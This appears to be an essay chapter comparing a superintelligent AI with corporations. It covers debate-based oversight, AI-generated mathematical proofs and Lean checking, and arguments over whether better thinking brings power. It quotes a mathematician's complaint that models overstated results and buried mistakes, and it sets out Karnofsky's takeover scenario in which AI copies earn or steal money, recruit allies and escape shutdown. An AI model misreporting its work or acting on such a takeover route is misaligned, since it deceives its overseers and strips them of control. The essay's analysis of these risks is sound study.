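In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a weak image-recognition program as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, but 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them to support rival answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues later tested debates in words in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They asked people questions about stories the people couldn't read, while two language models that could read them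 argued for different answers. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

These judges lacked information rather than intelligence, and could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports experiments in which weaker models judged stronger ones. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text. The results were mixed when the judge had all the information the debaters had but was less capable, which is the case that matters for a superintelligence.

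*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, makes some theoretical progress on the arguments that hide their flaws. In its method, one AI system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another estimates how likely each of these is to be true. The second system can express a general suspicion without finding the one false piece. This works if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. The argument about the 600-digit number isn't stable, because one false piece among a great many overturns it. It is not known how many important real arguments are stable.

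### When nobody can suggest a better plan

People oversee an organisation partly by noticing when it does something stupid. Arbital points out that a person can often see a better way to pursue a corporation's goals than the one it has chosen. An employee might see, for example, that the company should stop making a product that loses money on every sale. If an AI system were good enough at planning, people might no longer be able to see better options than the ones it chose.

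Arbital calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to a group of people, if they can't find a plan that they should expect to serve its goals better than its own plan. Today's chess programs have this property relative to every human player. A grandmaster who thinks the program has missed a better move has almost certainly overlooked something. An efficient agent can still be imperfect, since a stronger program might find a better move. It can also be efficient at chess but hopeless at everything else.

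Epistemic efficiency is the equivalent for beliefs. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to some people if they can't predict the direction of its errors. The usual example is the share price of a large company. Anyone who could reliably tell that the price was too low would buy shares until it wasn't. Arbital notes that the company itself lacks this property, and that its share price often falls after it does something foolish. Prediction markets can combine many people's forecasts into one good forecast, but according to Arbital, nobody knows how to combine their strategic judgement in the same way.

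Suppose a retailer's AI system buys a warehouse in what everybody thinks is the wrong town. If a human manager had bought it, the purchase would most likely be a mistake. With an instrumentally efficient system, either the purchase is better than it looks or the system has a different goal from the one its owners intended. Studying the purchase more closely may not tell them which. If they cancel every decision they disagree with, they lose the benefit of a better planner, and if they cancel none, they can't stop a system with the wrong goal. People can lose the ability to catch bad decisions using their own judgment even if each of the system's ideas is easy to understand once explained.

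An agent is cognitively uncontainable, relative to some people, if they can't think of all the options it might use and so can't prepare for each one. Arbital says that corporations in general aren't uncontainable, because other people can imagine most of what the people in them might do. An agent is strongly uncontainable if people couldn't see why one of its options would work even if they saw it in advance, because it depends on facts about the world that they don't know. A mediaeval craftsman given the plans for an air conditioner might understand every pipe and still not expect cold air to come out, since he doesn't know how gases change temperature when they expand. Arbital allows that a corporation could have this advantage if its researchers had discovered something nobody else knew. The builders of the first atomic bombs had this advantage over most of the world in 1944.

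Even the strong form doesn't require ideas that people can't understand. The craftsman would feel the cold air as soon as the machine was running, and a patient teacher could explain the physics to him in a few weeks. His ignorance is a difference in degree, as long as he has those weeks and someone willing to teach him.

### Moves that looked like mistakes

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that commentators at first suspected an error. AlphaGo estimated that the chance of a human player choosing the move was about one in ten thousand. The move proved important to AlphaGo's position, and AlphaGo won the game.

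If a company chose its Go moves by committee, someone might well have suggested AlphaGo's move 37, but the committee would probably have rejected it. People could see that the move was good only afterwards, when the game had shown what the stone was for. But professionals came to understand it quite well, and they have learned from Go programs since. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They found that players' decisions improved markedly after programs had surpassed humans, and that players also tried more new moves.

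In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for patterns that guided its play, discarded those that also appeared in human games, and kept only the remaining ones that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved these patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

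The study had only four players, so it shows that such teaching can work but doesn't measure how well. The researchers had good reason to choose concepts that were easy to teach, but that choice means the result can't show whether everything AlphaZero knows is teachable. An idea that people can't follow would have to be sought among the patterns they discarded, although a weaker program's failure to learn a pattern doesn't prove that a grandmaster would fail too.

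### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Mathematics is a better test than chess because a proof is a written chain of reasoning. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed that it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

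Checking of the manuscripts began well before people understood them. Some came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three, on which the other two depended, contained a sign error. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

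On the same day, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that hardly any of the proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. After a first look, she described the construction at the centre of the proof as "alien craziness". But her account doesn't suggest that the proof contains an idea she could never follow. Much of what she complained about was bad writing, such as irrelevant citations and claims scattered all over the paper. When she asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to put some of these claims together, it gave her reasonable statements of what the construction was supposed to do. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

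Some mathematicians even recognised their own work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems, though he was stunned by where the model had used it. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) went through 38 of the 372 groups looking for new methods that others could reuse, and separated them from familiar tools in new combinations. He could describe the methods well enough to judge, provisionally, which were new. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim has already found that a result on a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplifies his research, although he doubts that anyone understands the proof.

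It is easier for people to recognise that a result is correct than to recognise everything it is good for. Fraza.ua's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that researchers outside OpenAI later noticed that one of its proofs, about the limits of certain computing circuits, had solved a harder problem than the one the model had been working on. The proof was already public, but people still took time to find its most important consequence.

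Some of the difficulty in following an AI's reasoning may come from its unfamiliar style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with Euclid's, based on which earlier results each proof cited. Proofs from separate AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled Euclid's, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on the more complex propositions. Copies of an AI system seem to have similar ideas, at least here. But people have taught this geometry to schoolchildren for centuries, so a proof can be quite unlike a human one and still be easy to follow.

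### 250,000 pages

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude and published it only as about 17 million lines of Lean. Written out, it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library said that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had run it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

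Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof himself. He chose the approach and began with a simpler version of the problem that he did understand, and Claude then supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews in which mathematicians considered such a proof before it existed. One of them, Daniel Litt, distinguished between a proof that people can't understand because it is badly explained and one that is too complex to read in a lifetime. Alpöge's proof is currently both. A mathematician reading ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish it. A thousand mathematicians could divide it up and finish in five weeks, but each would know only 250 pages, and they might be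 little closer to understanding why the hypothesis is true than the 8 billion people were to understanding the memo.

Long before AI systems could write proofs, mathematicians had one that nobody fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many people many years and fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math recently translated the proof into Lean and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. But as with Boeing's airliner, each part had an author who understood it when they wrote it. Some parts of Alpöge's proof have never had a human author, so a patient outsider who wants to know why a step is there can ask only Claude.

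The proof's length may also be temporary. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and first proofs are often much clumsier than later ones. This doesn't always happen. In the interviews, the mathematician Terence Tao cited the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. A computer helped prove it in the 1970s by checking a huge number of cases, and Tao says there is still no conceptually clear proof. If the Riemann Hypothesis is similar, people may know that it is true without ever finding an explanation that one person can understand.

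Other results look more like a difference in degree, even on the production test. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that a single researcher, Tadeusz Balaban, developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. Nobody can test this, but Witten is well placed to judge because he helped write the official statement of the problem. The five physicists who examined the proof for OpenAI accepted it but said they did not claim to understand all of its 1,147 pages.

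### What the checker doesn't check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about, and that nobody has changed a definition to make it trivial. This was fairly easy for the Riemann Hypothesis because Lean's library already contained a statement of it. A few days after the release of the October results, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet compared many of the formal statements with the original problems.

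The written proof may also differ from the one that the software has checked. In September, OpenAI released a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen and his colleagues showed that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the checked result was true would have been studying an argument that the software hadn't checked.

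This matters because people will probably rely on AI systems for explanations too. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, said in the interviews that he hopes AI will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as at finding them. Moshkovitz's use of Astra is a small example. But a clear and satisfying explanation can still be wrong. After the first round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, Litt complained that models overstated published results or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes him as saying that "the models are not very honest". Lean can't check an explanation in ordinary language, so a reader who can't follow the original proof has trouble telling whether the explanation is faithful to it.

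AI can also help with this by looking for mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had found problems in it. Those problems were in a human argument, and people could judge whether each one was real. Pointing out a specific mistake is much more useful to a limited judge than saying that a proof is wrong, which is also why debate might work.

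So far, people have been able to recognise mathematical results that they couldn't produce or explain, because the problems are stated precisely and the proof checker Lean is unusually reliable. They have also understood at least some of the ideas within weeks. But Lean can't check a plan to reduce crime over twenty years. Splitting the plan into steps and letting AI systems argue about it would help only if somebody could find the important flaws. If the plan's real justification were 250,000 pages long, the people deciding on it would have to either trust a summary they couldn't check or turn down what might be very good advice.

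## Does better thinking bring greater power?

A plan achieves nothing until somebody carries it out, even if no human could have thought of it. Carrying it out usually takes money, equipment, permission and other people's help, and an AI system that is brilliant at planning may start with none of them. Its thinking could therefore differ from ours in kind while its power differs only in degree, and it might even be less powerful than the people around it.

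Arguments about AI risk often assume that better thinking brings greater power. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A superintelligence would be so much better than people at planning, persuasion and spotting patterns that it could probably anticipate whatever they tried. If it began to act against human interests, people would find it almost impossible to regain control.

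In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object to this step. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to have its full effect. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025) and propose to talk instead about capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. This distinction leaves open whether capability will bring power, but anyone who thinks it will has to explain how.

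### Clever people and clever animals

Grace agrees that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should outweigh them all. Elephants don't rule gnats, despite being far cleverer. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

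These examples are weaker than they look, because elephants want nothing from gnats and most members of Mensa aren't trying to govern anyone. One of Grace's readers points out that studies of IQ and income seldom cover IQs far above 130, where many of the richest people may be. Another objection is that humans are too alike for us to learn much about a superintelligence by comparing them. Grace replies that people differ a great deal at some tasks. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur is, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. That reply is fair for chess, but nobody has a similar scale for the ability to run a country.

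Parents and small children are a better example of a large gap. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, describes children who lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. The reviewer, a parent, compares plans to trap a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a raid on the cookies. The children can take advantage of a parent's inattention, but they know too little to see how they will be caught.

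Parents are also bigger than their children, own the house and have the law on their side. A fairer example would be a parent locked in a cell, with five-year-olds holding the only key. Most parents could probably still talk their way out, but it would take longer and depend on the children being willing to listen. A large enough advantage in planning and knowledge can make up for a bad starting position, though this example doesn't show how large it has to be.

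### Knowledge and permission

The example of Alice, the Stone Age genius, suggests that people owe most of their power to what others have worked out. This would hold an AI system back only if it couldn't use the same knowledge. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating, so they may be in an even stronger position than the usual argument assumes.

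They may have more trouble putting the knowledge to use. Someone who knows exactly how to build a chip factory still needs billions of dollars, a site, suppliers and planning permission. Grace points out that what people can do depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and that humans may choose not to treat AI systems this way. If a company rents out an AI system that writes advertisements, the company gets the fees. The system gains influence only if it can write advertisements that also further some aim of its own.

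For the same reason, she expects AI systems that are moderately better than people to add to the technology everyone shares. A household doesn't invent its own medicine and electronics, because it does much better by selling its work and buying what others make. An AI system that did the same would make its owners and customers more powerful, whether or not it gained power itself.

But newcomers can acquire resources. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spanish soldiers captured the ruler of the Inca Empire, which had millions of people. The Spaniards weren't cleverer than the Incas, but they had steel, horses and some experience of conquest elsewhere. Disease and a civil war had also weakened the empire, and many of its subjects were willing to fight for the Spanish. This fits Grace's view that power comes from inherited advantages more than from individual intelligence. It also shows that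 a small group can arrive with no local money, allies or legal standing and gain all three within a few years, if it is good at exploiting other people's quarrels. An AI system might not need to exploit anyone, since Argentina's planned "non-human corporations" would give AI agents some legal standing from the beginning.

### Tasks with little room for improvement

Nobody can be much better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because a competent adult never loses. Grace uses "headroom" to mean how far performance on a task could improve beyond the best human level. She suggests that forks have little headroom, since a handle with prongs on the end already gives people about 95% of a fork's value. Weather forecasting may also have little, because it soon becomes too hard for anyone.

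She expects more headroom in tasks that people do with clumsy methods, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads, and in tasks slowed only by the time it takes to think. She also expects a lot in competitive tasks, because a slightly better bid can win the whole contract. But if both sides have AI, their advantages may cancel out. She imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally incredible virtual defence lawyers, with the courts deciding much as they did before.

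Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real tasks are like chess, where computers have left people far behind. In many others, they argue, the remaining errors come mostly from chance, and skilled people are already close to the limit. Predicting an election is one of their examples. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, which on average is

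p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, so the perfect forecaster is less than 5% better.

That small advantage in accuracy might still earn a lot of money. If other people will sell a bet on this candidate at odds implying a 60% chance, the perfect forecaster can pay 60 pence for a bet worth 70 pence on average, a return of nearly 17%. With enough independent bets like this, the forecaster could become very rich before other people noticed and changed their prices. So the best performer at a task can gain a lot of power from it even when there is little room to outperform others.

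Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Barak and Edelman are similarly sceptical about persuasion in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), where they note that being cleverer than a dog doesn't help a person much in getting its bone.

More recent evidence counts against the idea that human experts are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because people who give to charity are often glad they did, and few would think they had acted against their interests.

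An AI system three times as persuasive as a human would also fail to persuade many people. If a canvasser got a donation from two people in a hundred, the system might get one from six. That wouldn't be enough to talk a particular guard into opening a door. But if the system needed only a few helpers and could talk to a million people at once, the same rate would give it 60,000. People might also become more resistant once they knew they were dealing with an AI, as they have to some kinds of advertising.

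### How far ahead it pays to think

Barak and Edelman, who are also computer scientists, accept for the sake of argument that an AI system could far outperform people in many fields, but they doubt that this would help it much with the long-term strategy it would need to take over the world. Others can test an engineer's bridge before anyone drives over it, but nobody can judge a leader's strategy for a company or a country with confidence until it has played out over years, among many people who are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman argue that such situations behave somewhat like the weather, so that beyond a certain point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

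A simple model shows why. Suppose that a forecast starts with a small error e, that the error doubles every d days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L. It is then useful for

T = d × log₂(L/e)

days. If errors double every two days, someone with measurements a thousand times as accurate can see only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. To see a year further ahead, they would need to make the initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller. In a system like this, no realistic amount of extra intelligence or data would make distant events predictable.

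Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from Sweden, where the army gave young men cognitive tests. They take average test scores and earnings from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
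| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on intelligence tests than the heads of large companies but earn about a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the kind of intelligence these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

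The table doesn't support their conclusion very well. The Swedish test used a nine-point scale whose top score is only about two standard deviations above the mean, so no occupation could have averaged three standard deviations above it. The heads of larger companies also score higher than the heads of smaller ones, as one would expect if intelligence helped. And the figures show who gets the job, which depends on ambition, charm and contacts as well as ability, but they can't show how well a company would do under someone far cleverer than any of these people.

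Someone can also be good at strategy without being able to predict the distant future. A driver crossing a continent doesn't know what the traffic will be like on the fourth day, but can change route when that day comes. Small advantages can also add up. If a company's decisions increased its wealth relative to a rival's by 1% each week, that ratio would grow more than 170-fold in ten years. No real company could keep this up, because the rival would copy it or the market would run out, but a company could get a long way ahead without looking further than the next week.

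One reader objects that an AI system would need to find only one long-range plan that gave it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. That asks too much, since they claim only that their conclusion is more likely than not. But the reader is right that a general tendency towards diminishing returns can have a few important exceptions.

The way developers train AI systems gives Barak and Edelman another reason to expect them to be best at short tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards it gets. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end and the reward comes only after the last step, the system will reach the reward in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task but in only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task, which leaves it very little to learn from. A system can play millions of games of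 chess, starting again after each one, but nobody can run a company for ten years and then go back to the start to try something else.

This argument was stronger in 2022, when reinforcement learning had rarely succeeded outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason through long problems. They can also reward a system for completing part of a task, or train it on many shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over. It is still uncertain how well these methods work for plans that take years.

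### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a rare chance to measure how large a disadvantage better thinking can overcome. Players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against one another. If a player with rating A meets one with rating B, the first player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
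|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest chess rating any human has reached is Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are above 3600. At these ratings, Carlsen could expect about three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because programs mostly play other programs and people mostly play people. Still, hardly anyone thinks a human could now win a match on equal terms.

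Programmers have sometimes given the human a head start to make games more interesting. In 2007, the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down, and won by 5½ to 2½. In 2016, the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the strongest players in the world. Its handicaps included a missing pawn, a knight in place of a rook, and several free moves for Nakamura at the start. Komodo won one game and drew the other three.

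Under the formula, Komodo's score of 62.5% corresponds to a rating advantage of about 90 points. If its real advantage was about 500 points, which is only a guess, the handicaps cancelled out around 400 of them. Four games are far too few for a precise estimate, but a very strong player can clearly still win after giving up something that would decide a game between equals.

The programs of that time could not overcome larger handicaps. In 2008, Rybka started without a knight and lost a match to John Meyer, a master well below grandmaster strength. More recently, a version of the program Leela adapted for such games has beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, at least in fast games, partly by creating complicated positions in which people tend to make mistakes. People do better when they have more time to think, and a careful grandmaster with several hours should still beat any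 program that starts without its queen. So a large enough disadvantage in resources still decides the result even in a game where computers are vastly better than people, though the disadvantage has to be larger than it once did.

It is hard to say how far this applies outside chess. A chess program has complete information about the board and the rules, and can practise against itself as often as its developers like. Its opponent must make one move at a time and can't call the police, change the rules or switch the computer off. In these respects, chess makes superior thinking look more powerful than it would be elsewhere.

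In other respects, the chess comparison makes superior thinking look less powerful. A program that starts without a knight can't earn the money to buy one or persuade one of its opponent's pieces to change sides, whereas Pizarro did something very like that. The program also can't choose a different game that suits it better. A clever AI system with few resources might spend its first few years quietly acquiring more. If nobody stopped it, its initial disadvantage would matter less than a missing knight does.

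### People with AI tools

If people can use AI too, they don't have to face a superior AI system with only their own brains. Grace argues that an AI agent making pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a late-2022 artist using an AI image generator. Barak and Edelman don't think a company run entirely by AI would clearly beat one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

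They conclude that powerful AI systems with long-term goals could take over only if they were much more useful, in several important areas, than AI that does short tasks. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with the AI that does short tasks. For example, it might help to prove that the software controlling a power station has no weakness a hacker could use.

An agent that did everything itself would still have some advantages over people with tools. It would know the final goal at every stage, unlike a tool that handles one part of a project. It could also use its abilities more smoothly, much as people who are quick at mental arithmetic use it more often than people who have to find a calculator. Grace thinks this smoothness matters most for brief, unimportant tasks. Quick arithmetic may help people buy cheaper groceries, but anyone choosing a mortgage has time to find a calculator.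 If she is right, people with tools would be at the greatest disadvantage when events move fast, and at the least on large projects that take months.

Chess gives less reason to hope that people can keep up this way. Barak and Edelman report that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program regularly beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, and they presume that the human would now add nothing. A person with the best program can still match another copy of it, but only by playing whatever it recommends. One of Grace's readers argues more generally that if AI is better than a person at every part of the work, two AI systems will beat a person paired with one.

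A chief executive who approved every recommendation because she could never improve on it would be like that chess player. She would be useful only as a safeguard, and only if she could tell when something had gone wrong. That is still a reason to employ her. Grace argues that because people can't yet verify an AI system's goals, they may prefer a human to a somewhat better machine for jobs where trust matters. How much worse a human they would accept depends on how much money they would lose.

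Even a large gain in capability can have a small effect on results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, if it was about 36% of the work, and programmers did it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. The rest might be testing, or deciding what to build. This calculation is only illustrative, because 180% is the top of a range and more activity isn't quite the same as faster work.

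The lack of extra downloads would be harder for better AI to fix. An AI system that also did the testing and planning might increase releases much more, but people wouldn't have any more time to use the results. But the study is about people who use AI to do their ordinary jobs. An AI system trying to break into a computer network would need working code, but it wouldn't need customers.

In a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintained that AI is a normal technology unless and until there is some discontinuity. He meant that AI systems might repeatedly improve themselves, a possibility he said he wasn't losing sleep over. *at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their own essays, lists one from August 2026 that argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are not many, and a finding about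 current agents may not hold for later ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Given Narayanan's qualification, the two sides disagree less about a superintelligence than about whether anyone is likely to build one soon.

### A very large number of ordinary minds

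Most of these doubts concern AI systems that are cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the research funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might overpower humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

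Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. That many operations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year. The result depends entirely on the two starting numbers, which nobody knew in 2022. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be only about three million copies.

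Even so, this argument avoids several of Grace's objections. With several hundred million minds available, no single genius would have to do the work of the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand people. Grace also says that whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they can do in total, which Karnofsky estimates. A task with little room for improvement on human performance wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, because the copies would win by doing more work rather than better work.

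The copies would begin without bodies, property or weapons. Karnofsky suggests that they could earn or steal money, recruit human allies, and eventually establish a place where people couldn't easily switch them off. People have done each of these things before, so none requires an idea beyond human understanding. But doing them all without anyone noticing would be hard, and human criminals who try usually have only a few accomplices to worry about.

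The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the copies are on the same side. Three hundred million workers doing separate tasks for different customers don't act together as an army does. Even copies that shared an aim might coordinate badly, as today's AI agents often do, and carrying out a secret plan would take much more coordination than building a wall in Minecraft.

If Karnofsky is right, AI could be dangerous without differing in kind from a corporation. A corporation would also be dangerous if it had 300 million capable employees who never left, slept or asked for wages, and who all worked toward its goals. No real corporation is nearly that large or united.

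Grace's doubts would also matter less if developers kept making AI more capable, since a missing knight stopped being decisive once chess programs had improved enough. Grace accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else about the situation changed, and mainly doubts that it would happen quickly. A slow change would give people years of experience with less capable systems, and better AI tools of their own, though they might not use either well.

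If the change were slow, AI systems might never need to defeat anyone. They could gradually make more of the decisions while still working for people and obeying the law. The trustees of a pension fund might still own shares in a thousand companies, all run by AI systems, and vote at every annual meeting without understanding anything on the agenda.

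## What keeps corporations in check, and would it restrain an AI?

Shareholders are only one of the checks on a company, and those who vote without understanding the agenda, such as pension trustees, would still keep all their legal rights. Staff can refuse to do something, resign or talk to a journalist, and they have some influence over the company because it needs people to do its work. A court can send its executives to prison. Rivals, regulators and customers watch it from outside. If AI systems ran the company, some of these checks would continue much as before and others would disappear, even if its legal registration stayed the same.

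### How well the checks work now

Most corporate fraud probably never comes to light. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much does by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and investors. The estimate uses a basic rule of probability:

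Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught, given fraud)

Researchers can count the companies caught committing fraud, but to estimate how many commit it, they also need to know the chance that a fraud gets caught. Suppose, for illustration, that frauds came to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients, which faced extra scrutiny after the scandal, and at 3% of other companies. If the two groups had committed fraud at the same rate before the scandal, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, and fewer if the extra scrutiny also missed some.

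The actual estimate was also about a third (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). From this, Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, which mostly means misleading investors. About 41% misreport their accounts in ways that aren't clerical errors. They estimate that fraud costs 1.6% of the companies' market value each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

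The result assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this, but doubt is natural, because Andersen was Enron's auditor. The frauds are also only alleged, since the companies settled the lawsuits before a verdict, and some may have been honest mistakes. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these figures that society tightly controls corporations.

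The checks on corporations can fail for decades, as they did with tobacco companies. In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies took out newspaper advertisements that denied there was any proof. In 1994, the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, although a lawyer at one of the companies had written in 1963 that it was. None of the seven went to prison, but in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the industry had deceived the public for decades.

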